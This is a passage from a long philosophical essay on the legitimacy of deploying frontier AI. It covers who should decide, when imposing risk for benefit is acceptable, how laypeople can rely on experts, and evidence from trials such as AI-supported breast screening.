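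Political philosophers call the question of who should have a vote the boundary problem. A vote can't settle it, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part. Pettit explicitly sets the question aside and assumes a world divided into states, each answerable to its own citizens.

One common proposal is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. This would give the Kenyan patient a say, but the affected group might be nearly everyone alive, and it can be impossible to identify before anyone knows what the model will do. Another proposal is to include only those whom the decision binds, as a law binds residents. This is much easier to apply, but an American licence doesn't bind anyone in Kenya, so the patient would have no vote however great the danger.

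Governments could decide together by treaty, which would give people abroad some protection but not an equal say. If each state had one vote, as in the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people would count for as much as India's more than a billion. Some governments also don't answer to their own people. And if every state had a veto, any one of nearly 200 governments could block a project that most of the world wanted.

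A country that refuses a release affects foreigners too, since patients abroad may lose a treatment that the model would have found. Its voters therefore make a decision for outsiders whichever way they vote. Before deciding, they can consult foreign governments and the people most exposed, as countries often do before building a nuclear plant near a border. They can also make the developer liable for harm abroad. These steps would give outsiders a hearing and some compensation, but the decision would still belong to voters whom the outsiders can't remove or outvote.

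## Arguments about imposing risk for the sake of benefit

Voters with an undisputed right to decide would still have to work out how much danger they may impose on other people. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking it is itself a violation. If any chance were enough, nobody would be allowed to drive through a town, so some risk must be permissible. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. It is hard to say when those considerations are strong enough.

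### Adding up gains and losses

On the simplest view, a risk is acceptable if its expected benefit is greater than its expected harm. This works well for decisions that repeat many times, because good and bad luck average out. If a seat-belt law lowers the expected number of road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, actual deaths will fall by about 100 a year.

Hansson points out that this argument fails for rare or unique events. Suppose we must choose between a 1-in-1,000 chance that 50 people die and a 1-in-10 chance that one person dies. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.05 against 0.1), but in a single decision nobody knows which option will kill more people. A company can rely on averages when it ships thousands of small software updates, but not when it ships a release that might cause a catastrophe. If the catastrophe ended civilisation, no later decisions could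 make up for it.

The total also leaves out who gains and who loses, as it did with the translators. In one of Hansson's examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. Otherwise the factory must vent the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if he is sent and 10 if he isn't, so the calculation favours sending him. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse because sending him would be unfair to him. Ten expected deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and some people would send him anyway. But they would probably want to know whether he had volunteered, which the calculation leaves out.

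### What each person could reject

According to contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an action must be justifiable to each person separately. It is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject on their own behalf. People can't pool their complaints, so no number of mild headaches outweighs one person's death.

This is clear enough when we know what will happen to everyone. For risks, the answer depends on when we compare the complaints. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains the difference with a case from the philosopher Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but paralyses one leg in each. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.

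Judging *ex ante*, or before the outcome, we compare each child's prospects. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health, so it is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. It is the better bet for every child, so nobody can reasonably reject it. Judging *ex post*, or after the outcome, we compare how the children end up. If we choose the second vaccine, about 1,000 will die, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. On this view, we should choose the first.

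A useful AI system that makes rare but fatal mistakes raises the same problem. A diagnostic system may improve every patient's prospects even though it will almost certainly kill someone. A strict ex post standard would forbid the system if the other gains to patients were modest, and it would probably forbid most driving too.

The ex ante test can also be too permissive. Rüger imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must let him either kill the person in the weak box or moderately injure the other 25. If you can see that a hostage named Zeta is in the weak box, both tests require you to save her. If the glass is opaque, each hostage has only a 1-in-26 chance of being the one who dies, and letting the villain kill gives each of them better prospects. The ex ante test then permits the killing. Rüger sees no reason why hiding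 the victim's identity should matter.

This matters for AI because a developer can often choose how much to find out. If it never checks which patients its system misdiagnoses, the victims stay unidentified and the release is easier to justify to everyone. Under Frick's version of the test, however, ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would cost more than we can reasonably expect anyone to spend, so a developer that could identify the patients at risk with a cheap study would have to do it.

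*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of a useful but risky practice deserve compensation. If a patient's prospects were good beforehand, the view seems to leave her no complaint when an AI system harms her. It may be best to use both tests, judging beforehand whether to allow a system and afterwards what its deployer owes the people it harmed.

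### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Hansson reaches his own rule by correcting simpler ones. He first rejects the rule that a risk is acceptable if it brings a greater benefit to *somebody*, because this lets some people exploit others. Requiring a greater benefit for the person exposed is too strict, because I could then forbid a stranger's driving, which does me no good.

If you and I may both drive, we each accept a risk from the other and both gain. People can also exchange different risks. You may live near a factory whose product I use, while I live near one whose product you use. Hansson therefore concludes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He requires the system to be equitable because a society could otherwise give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were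 only slightly better off than they would be outside society.

Under this rule, a developer has to justify the risk it imposes on each person. Patients in a rich country might accept some extra risk of cyberattack from a new model if it also helped secure their hospital's software and they shared in its other benefits. A patient in Kenya whose hospital faced the same attackers without getting the security fixes would have a good complaint, however much the world gained in total.

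The rule is hard to apply, as Hansson partly admits when he calls it preliminary. It doesn't specify how large a share is fair or which benefits belong to the system, so a developer could claim credit for everything technology has ever done for the patient. The rule also can't create a fair system by itself, because much of the sharing happens through taxes, health care and liability law.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) takes a more practical approach, starting by listing who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. A company's directors may decide to release an AI system and profit from it while other people's hospitals face most of the danger. If the risk is human extinction, the directors are exposed too, but so is everyone who had no part in the decision.

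### Jumping the bridge

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump a rising bridge, which would save them five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. He expects any sane passenger to refuse. He thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason for restraint, because nobody has reliable estimates of the risk and billions of lives may be at stake. The analogy understates the benefits, because a powerful AI system could do far more good than saving five minutes. Häggström acknowledges this but thinks the possible loss is even greater.

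Häggström doesn't demand zero risk, since even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war. He wouldn't object to an AI model with a 1-in-10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. A one-in-a-million chance is harder to dismiss. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. This is an average over two possible outcomes: almost certainly nobody would die, but otherwise everyone would. He gives the figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still dispute how to reason about tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

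Some people would accept much more risk. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2 per cent. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he explained that this was the risk he would tolerate, not his estimate of the actual risk, though he also put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the level of risk below which someone would let AI development continue.

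A Faust parameter describes how much risk one person would accept. If Aaronson were risking only his own life, accepting a 2 per cent chance of losing it might be his own business, but his willingness to take that risk gives him no right to impose it on anyone else.

Häggström also warns against applying the parameter to one release at a time. If a 2 per cent risk is acceptable for one model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's models. Suppose each release independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one of *n* releases does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which first exceeds 50 per cent at the 35th release. To keep the total risk to 2 per cent over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

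The releases may not be independent. If the danger came from a flaw that all models shared, surviving the first ten releases would be some evidence that the flaw was harmless, and the total risk would grow more slowly. But later models are more capable, so their risks could be higher than 2 per cent. Somebody still has to keep track of the total risk, which no company can control by looking only at its own next release.

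### What delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is less like a reckless gamble than like a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Waiting is also dangerous, because about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a superintelligent system might prevent many of these deaths.

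His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by stopping ageing. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. This result depends heavily on the size of the gain; if success added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

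The average also hides disagreements between people. For the same 20-year gain, an older person who expected to live another ten years would be better off accepting any risk up to 67 per cent, whereas a younger person who expected another 60 years should refuse anything above 25 per cent.

Bostrom also considers waiting for safety research to reduce the danger. Waiting helps little if the research makes almost no progress, and needn't last long if progress is very fast. Under many of his assumptions, the best delay is at most a few years, and he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that the best date overall also depends on other important factors.

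In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that the calculation omits future generations, and that most people wouldn't accept anything like these odds in return for a very long life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He seems right about who should decide, but if a system really would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, delaying it by six months would still mean about 500 more deaths. A developer can count only the deaths its own system would prevent, though, not all 170,000 that occur each day.

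Aaronson uses the history of nuclear power to warn that caution can cause harm. He argues that campaigners who made nuclear power slow and expensive to build left the world more dependent on fossil fuels, and so helped cause climate change. In his account, they compared nuclear power with perfect safety when the real alternative was coal.

### If others go ahead

A developer may argue that holding back its system would not be safe, because a rival will release a similar one anyway. The strength of this argument depends on how the developer's release would change the total risk. Suppose the rival's system carries a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe and the developer's carries 1 per cent. If customers would choose the safer system and the rival would then abandon its own, the developer's release would cut the risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. If both systems were released and their risks were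 independent, the total would rise to 1 − 0.97 × 0.99, or about 4 per cent.

The developer is usually guessing which of these will happen, and it has a commercial reason to guess the first. Its rival can make the same argument, so each may go ahead because it expects the other to. Häggström accepts that this reasoning helps explain how AI companies behave, but denies that it excuses them. A company that sincerely believed the argument would have good reason to support rules that bind both itself and its rivals.

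### Thresholds and tests

Such rules need some limit on acceptable risk. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 technology companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes limits on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do, and on the likelihood and severity of harm. It recommends leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates and involving many different groups in setting the limits.

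Most existing thresholds concern capabilities or use loose phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for someone making a biological weapon, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. But the harm a capability causes also depends on who gets the model, what they want to do and how well their targets are defended. California's law on frontier systems is more exact about severity, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But that definition doesn't set the probability at which the risk makes a release unacceptable. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that many frameworks used for other risks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

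Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating two decisions that AI regulation usually combines. A public authority would first announce the highest failure rate it will accept and the conditions under which the system must meet it. Engineers would then test whether the system meets that standard. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, a figure that came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. Speed limits involve a similar choice, because a society that sets them accepts some deaths in return for faster travel. Levy and Perl find that no major AI regulatory framework gives a comparable number.

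Testing can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a medical chatbot gives no dangerous advice in 30,000 randomly chosen test conversations. Its makers can then be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 conversations, provided that real patients ask the same sorts of questions. At ten million conversations a year, one failure in 10,000 would mean 1,000 dangerous answers a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the other answers help, what patients would do without the chatbot, and how much weight their deaths and recoveries should get. Choosing 95 per cent confidence rather than 99 also depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

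A developer that doesn't state a tolerable rate of harm still chooses one when it decides which test score is good enough for release. Raman and colleagues observe that such judgements can be implicit in tests, which makes the judgements hard for outsiders to challenge. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats defining acceptable risk in terms of actual harm as an unsolved problem, and includes affected members of the public among those who should help solve it.

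An overall failure rate doesn't show how the failures are distributed among patients. If a medical chatbot gave all its dangerous answers to the 5 per cent of patients who spoke a minority dialect, an overall rate of one in 10,000 would mean one in 500 for them. An authority that set only an overall rate would have decided, perhaps without noticing, that those patients may face 20 times the average risk.

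## Arguments about relying on experts when the public cannot assess the risk

Patients who spoke a minority dialect would probably never learn that their chatbot was more dangerous than other people's. Nearly everyone is in a similar position with a frontier system, because judging its risks takes technical knowledge that few people have and evidence that the developer may keep private. This ignorance is a problem for every account of the right to deploy. People may consent without understanding the risks or trust the developer without evidence, and a majority that votes to approve a release may be guessing. On Raz's account, a benefit that people cannot check gives the developer no authority.

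People also have little reason to learn more. Thomas Christiano (2012), in *Deliberative Systems*, discusses the economist Anthony Downs's argument that voters are rationally ignorant. One vote almost never changes an election, so a voter gains almost nothing from months of studying policy. Christiano adds that even conscientious citizens have jobs and families, and that experts are laypeople outside their own subjects. An engineer who helped train a model may know no more than a bus driver about how its release would affect wages.

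### Choosing which expert to believe

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates asks whether people can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks a modern version of the question: whether a layperson who hears two experts disagree can tell which one to trust. John Hardwig had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman disagrees, because people who can't follow an expert's reasons may still have evidence that the expert has good ones. He looks for that evidence in experts' arguments, their agreement with other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

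A layperson usually can't judge the experts' arguments but can notice how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Readers can likewise check whether a developer has replied to criticisms of its safety report. But critics can only object to what the developer has published, and a developer can pay for fluent replies. Goldman warns that quick, polished answers may result from coaching.

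Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion, even if he is usually right. More exactly, once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second expert's agreement adds support only if the second would be more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Ten commentators who call a model safe after reading the developer's report, without testing the model, add very little evidence beyond the report.

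Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because a degree shows that established experts approved of someone's training. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that its holder can train a model, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what a criminal gang will do with it.

Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests more easily than they can assess the risk itself. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have funded studies of their most promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to make a reader cautious. Many of the people who know most about frontier AI systems work for the companies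 that sell them. Independent researchers have interests too, since alarming results can attract grants, so a layperson can't simply believe the opposite of what the company says.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of which experts to trust. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was right. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way, such as a forecast that attackers won't get past a new safeguard within a year. But a clean record is weak evidence that a company's releases won't cause a catastrophe. If each release had a 1 per cent chance of causing one, the company would still have about an 82 per cent chance of making 20 releases without a catastrophe (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82), and its record would look the same as that of a company whose releases were almost perfectly safe. Smaller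 failures provide more evidence if companies report them, but a company that predicts them well may still be unable to predict large ones.

Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic about whether laypeople can solve the problem. For frontier AI, experts' interests and independence seem the most useful things to check, because checking them doesn't require understanding the model.

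### What an inspector's word is worth

How much an assurance of safety lowers the risk depends on who gives it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new systems are unsafe, and that the developer passes every safe system but also passes 80 per cent of unsafe ones, whether through optimism or because it failed to look hard enough. It will pass 900 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones. The chance that a system it has passed is unsafe is therefore 80 ÷ 980, or about 8 per cent, which is barely lower than the 10 per cent chance before the assessment.

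If 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe, an inspector who passes every safe system and 20 per cent of the unsafe ones will pass 900 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones. The chance that a system that passes is unsafe is then 20 ÷ 920, or about 2 per cent. A second inspector who was equally good and made mistakes independently would miss only 4 of those 20, and the chance would fall to about 0.4 per cent. If the second inspector only read the first one's report and agreed, the chance would stay at about 2 per cent.

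The public doesn't know the real error rates, and a developer may sincerely believe that it catches nearly every problem. But people don't need exact figures to see that an assurance is weak evidence if the person giving it would probably have given it whether or not it was true. So even when outside evaluators work inside a laboratory, there is reason to ask who chose them, who pays them and whether they can publish a bad result.

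### What 272 experts thought

Asking many experts is another way to avoid relying on one company. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of these, they put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at more than 10 per cent if companies and governments carried on as before. For dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent, falling to 12 per cent if companies and governments made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

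A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so these aren't all forecasts of mass death. The figures may be too high, because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They also saw one another's answers, so their final ratings are less independent than 272 separate opinions. However, an expert who changes their mind after weighing a good reason adds more information than one who simply copies the majority.

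The experts rated AI users and other members of the public as the most vulnerable to these risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes disagreements about vulnerability as largely factual and disagreements about responsibility as largely normative. The public therefore has more reason to defer to the experts about who is likely to be harmed than about who should be responsible for preventing the harm.

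### Knowing better and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that people who know what should be done therefore have a right to rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people make better political judgements than others. But even a skilled surgeon needs the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to rule by experts.

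Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, but not to everyone. People who believe that their race should rule others, for example, don't qualify. But a qualified view can still be mistaken. Even if the pope knew God's will, atheists could reasonably doubt it, so his knowledge wouldn't justify forcing Catholic doctrine on them. Similarly, a developer's engineers may know that a model is safe, but people can reasonably doubt the engineers because the developer pays them.

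The economist Bryan Caplan, who has argued for giving economists more power over policy, replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to being circular. Caplan's reply works against the view that numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund also rejects that view, because equal influence alone would justify tossing a coin as well as voting. His model is a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are fairly good at finding the truth. On this view, expertise can help to make a procedure legitimate without giving experts a right to rule. A regulator's engineers may have the right to stop a release because a legislature, with good reason to choose people who understood AI, gave it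 to them.

Steingrüber and Baum are a little more sympathetic to experts on questions of value. They think that certainty about which values were correct would justify building them into an AI model, though nobody has that certainty. Estlund would still ask whether everyone with a qualified point of view could accept the experts' claim to know. Peter's doubt, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, is more practical: political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. The long-term effects of a new general-purpose model seem to be a clear example.

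### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

Christiano tries to reconcile expertise with political equality by having citizens choose society's basic aims and the trade-offs between them, while experts work out the means. He thinks citizens are well placed to choose aims because they learn about their values and interests in everyday life. Voters might decide, for instance, that new medicines are worth a slightly higher risk of cyberattack but not any appreciable risk of mass death. Engineers would then look for tests and safeguards that met those terms.

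This works only if experts serve the aims that citizens chose and politicians don't ignore the experts. Christiano describes four safeguards:

- **Solidarity:** members of a party or campaign group can trust its experts more readily because they share the same aims.
- **Overlapping understanding:** an economist can explain a finding to a policy analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to the public.
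- **Competition:** rival parties have a reason to expose each other's mistakes.
- **Sanctions:** experts who make clear errors can lose their reputations, and politicians can lose office.

Politicians needn't know which scientific theory is best. Christiano thinks they can legitimately act on any theory that has substantial support among experts.

The safeguards are weaker for frontier AI. If only the developer's staff can examine a model, nobody outside the company can learn enough about it to inform others. Rival developers have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but not a weakness that all their models share. Christiano warns that when one group in society funds the experts, their work may come to reflect that group's interests and background. He wants many different groups to support research of their own. For example, a nurses' union might pay for a study of how diagnostic software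 fails on busy wards, a problem that a developer might never think to investigate.

### The choice inside "safe enough"

Aims are also hard to separate from means, because technical findings can contain choices about which mistakes to risk. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) gives the example of testing whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals usually get cancer whether or not they are dosed, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as a real effect. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors at once. Researchers therefore have to consider whether it would be worse to leave people exposed to a poison or to restrict a harmless chemical.

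Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice, because real tests, unlike the inspections in the earlier calculation, also fail some safe systems. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe. A strict pass mark stops 90 unsafe systems and 270 safe ones, while a lenient mark stops 60 unsafe systems and 30 safe ones. Switching to the lenient mark would release 240 more safe systems and 30 more unsafe ones. This would be an improvement only if the harm from each unsafe system were less than eight times the benefit from each safe one.

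A report that a system is "safe enough" therefore reflects a judgment about this ratio as well as about the tolerable rate of harm. Douglas observes that scientists usually take their level of statistical significance from their field's custom or their software's settings.

The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that scientists should leave such judgements to the people who use their results. Douglas replies that the public treats scientists' statements as authoritative, so a mistaken one can do harm. Scientists also make many of these judgements earlier, when they select methods and classify and interpret data, and the officials who use the results never see those judgements. For instance, an AI evaluator has to decide whether a half-correct recipe for a toxin counts as dangerous help.

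A legislature can still make the largest choices. It could set the ratio of harm to benefit in advance, much as Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set the tolerable failure rate. It could also require evaluators to report results under more than one pass mark. Evaluators can publish the rule they used to mark half-correct recipes, since nobody can hold a vote on each one, and let outsiders re-mark a sample of the answers.

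### A panel explains a result about encryption

In November 2026 the public had to rely on experts to find out whether AI had broken modern encryption. Anthropic had used unreleased Claude models to study lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of the encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. On 16 November it shared the results privately with several cryptographers. Rumours of a breakthrough spread online, and researchers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess such advances, according to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026).

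CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published on 30 November, explained Anthropic's results, the most prominent of which was a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, the family that underlies two American encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel found that the attack did not break the standards, because it needed vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already infeasible. It would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The result mattered because it showed that enlarging the lattices in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected the attack to improve but didn't know whether improved versions would threaten the standards, and it advised organisations to continue moving to the new systems.

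This was a favourable case for relying on experts. The panel gave its own view, not Anthropic's, and other cryptographers could check the published mathematics. Journalists then passed on the main point, as Christiano would hope. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, tells readers in the headline that the research is not a reason to worry. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, complains that the earlier rumours had made the situation seem catastrophic, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. However, the rumours had time to spread in the two weeks between Anthropic's private disclosure and the panel's statement.

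The panel went beyond the mathematics when it recommended standardising a wider range of encryption systems "even at some cost in efficiency", a judgement about how much speed to give up for security. It stated this trade-off openly and left the decision to standards bodies. CIRG also disclosed that it had used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need, so people who relied on the panel were also relying partly on AI.

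The panel assessed a mathematical result and didn't try to judge whether the models that found it were safe to deploy. It also asked AI laboratories to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a system is strong or nobody has tried hard to break it.

### Deferring, informing or refraining

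A public that cannot assess the risk can defer to experts, become better informed, or ask developers to wait until the risk is better understood.

Deferring takes the least effort, but its value depends on the expert. In the earlier calculation, accepting the developer's word would mean releasing 900 safe systems and 80 unsafe ones. The benefits would outweigh the harm only if each unsafe system did less than about 11 times as much harm as each safe one did good. The inspector passed only 20 unsafe systems, so relying on the inspector would raise that limit to 45 times. Deferring to a good inspector is therefore reasonable when the possible harm is moderate.

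Better information won't make most people experts, but they can understand who tested a system, who paid for the tests, how often such tests fail and who would be harmed if this one failed. Knowing this may be enough for a patient deciding whether to let AI software read a scan. It is less useful to someone who can't avoid the system, unless it helps them vote or object. Developers can also choose what to disclose. Whether public deliberation leaves people better informed needs to be tested by experiment.

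Refraining from deployment is most attractive when a mistake would be irreversible and nobody independent can inspect the system. But in the calculation, it would keep back 900 safe systems to stop 100 unsafe ones. The public would also still need experts to judge how serious the danger is and when it has passed. A pause is most useful if somebody spends it gathering evidence. If the developer has already passed its own system, six months of waiting would leave the risk at 8 per cent, while six months of good independent inspection could reduce it to 2 per cent or stop the release.

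## Measurements of the benefits and harms of deployed AI

Once an AI system is deployed, researchers can count outcomes that inspectors could previously only estimate, such as cancers found, hours saved, jobs lost and computers broken into. These counts are the main check on a developer's forecasts, so anyone who grounds the authority to deploy AI in expected benefit needs them. But to measure AI's effect, researchers must also know what would have happened without it, and some studies are much better than others at establishing that.

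### A randomised trial of cancer screening

Randomised trials give the most reliable comparison, because chance decides who gets the new treatment and the groups are otherwise alike on average. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software sorted the scans by risk and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the rest.

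Screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.031). In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly cleared, so the AI group didn't find more cancers simply by raising more false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and a 44 per cent fall in radiologists' reading workload. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis had found 6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000, a difference of about a fifth that narrowly missed statistical significance even with 80,033 women.

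The researchers mainly compared rates of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after the last scan missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the results were consistent with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, and they succeeded because even the 18 per cent increase is within that limit. This result does not prove that AI prevents interval cancers.

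Women benefited when radiologists caught their cancers sooner, and the health service benefited by saving radiologists' time. Nobody was obviously worse off, although a few women may have had cancers that only a second radiologist would have noticed, which might not show up in the averages. None of these figures measures deaths. Finding a tumour helps only if the tumour would have done harm, but according to the position paper, most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them helped.

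This trial is among the strongest evidence of benefit a study can provide. The researchers registered it and chose its main outcome in advance, and Swedish cancer charities, cancer centres and government paid for it. Patients could find out from it whether the software helps, as Raz's theory requires.

But the software was a narrow tool. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* identifies it as Transpara, a neural network that reads mammograms. It can't write code, answer a customer's letter or attack a hospital, so its success does not show that releasing a general-purpose model was beneficial. The same kind of trial would also be hard to run on such a release. Researchers could give the model to a random half of a town's residents, but criminals who had it could attack people in both halves, and employers could cut jobs in both. Comparing the halves would miss any harm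 that fell on them equally.

### Forecasting the same storm

Hurricane forecasts allow a good comparison without randomisation. An AI model and a national weather service can both predict where the same storm will be in three days, and anyone can then see which was closer. If the AI model missed by 150 kilometres on average over a season and the official forecasts by 200, the AI model was more accurate for those storms. A season has only a few storms, though, and one erratic hurricane can change the average.

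Official forecasters can also look at the AI model's prediction before they publish their own. If they do, the official forecast no longer shows how well people would forecast without AI, and a small gap between the two forecasts may mean only that the forecasters used the model well.

A more accurate forecast does not make people safer by itself. People on the coast benefit if officials use it to evacuate the right towns, and people further along the coast benefit if they can stay at home. A model that is better on average can still be wrong about a particular storm, and people can die as a result. As with mammography, the gains come mainly from specialised tools. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, include weather forecasting in their inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, which they distinguish from general-purpose language models such as Google's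 Gemini.

### Hours saved by scientists

The same study's survey of scientists did cover general-purpose models, and respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports a sample of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The survey had no comparison group, and each scientist had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, which is especially hard for work they might not otherwise have attempted. Most of the study's authors also work for Google, which sells Gemini, though they do report that the scientists spent substantial time checking AI's output, had growing backlogs of untested hypotheses, and leaned towards safer questions.

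Testing backlogs explain why the hours AI saves scientists may not lead to more discoveries. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI helps its staff produce 40 instead of 20, it will still test ten. The staff may choose better ones, but the main result could be a longer list of untested hypotheses. Scientists benefit either way, at least by escaping some tedious work, but patients waiting for a treatment benefit only if testing speeds up too.

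AI may help individual scientists without helping science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify research that had relied on AI, and found that AI tools increased individual scientists' impact but narrowed the focus of science overall. If everyone uses AI where it works best, more scientists may have successful careers while fewer subjects get attention.

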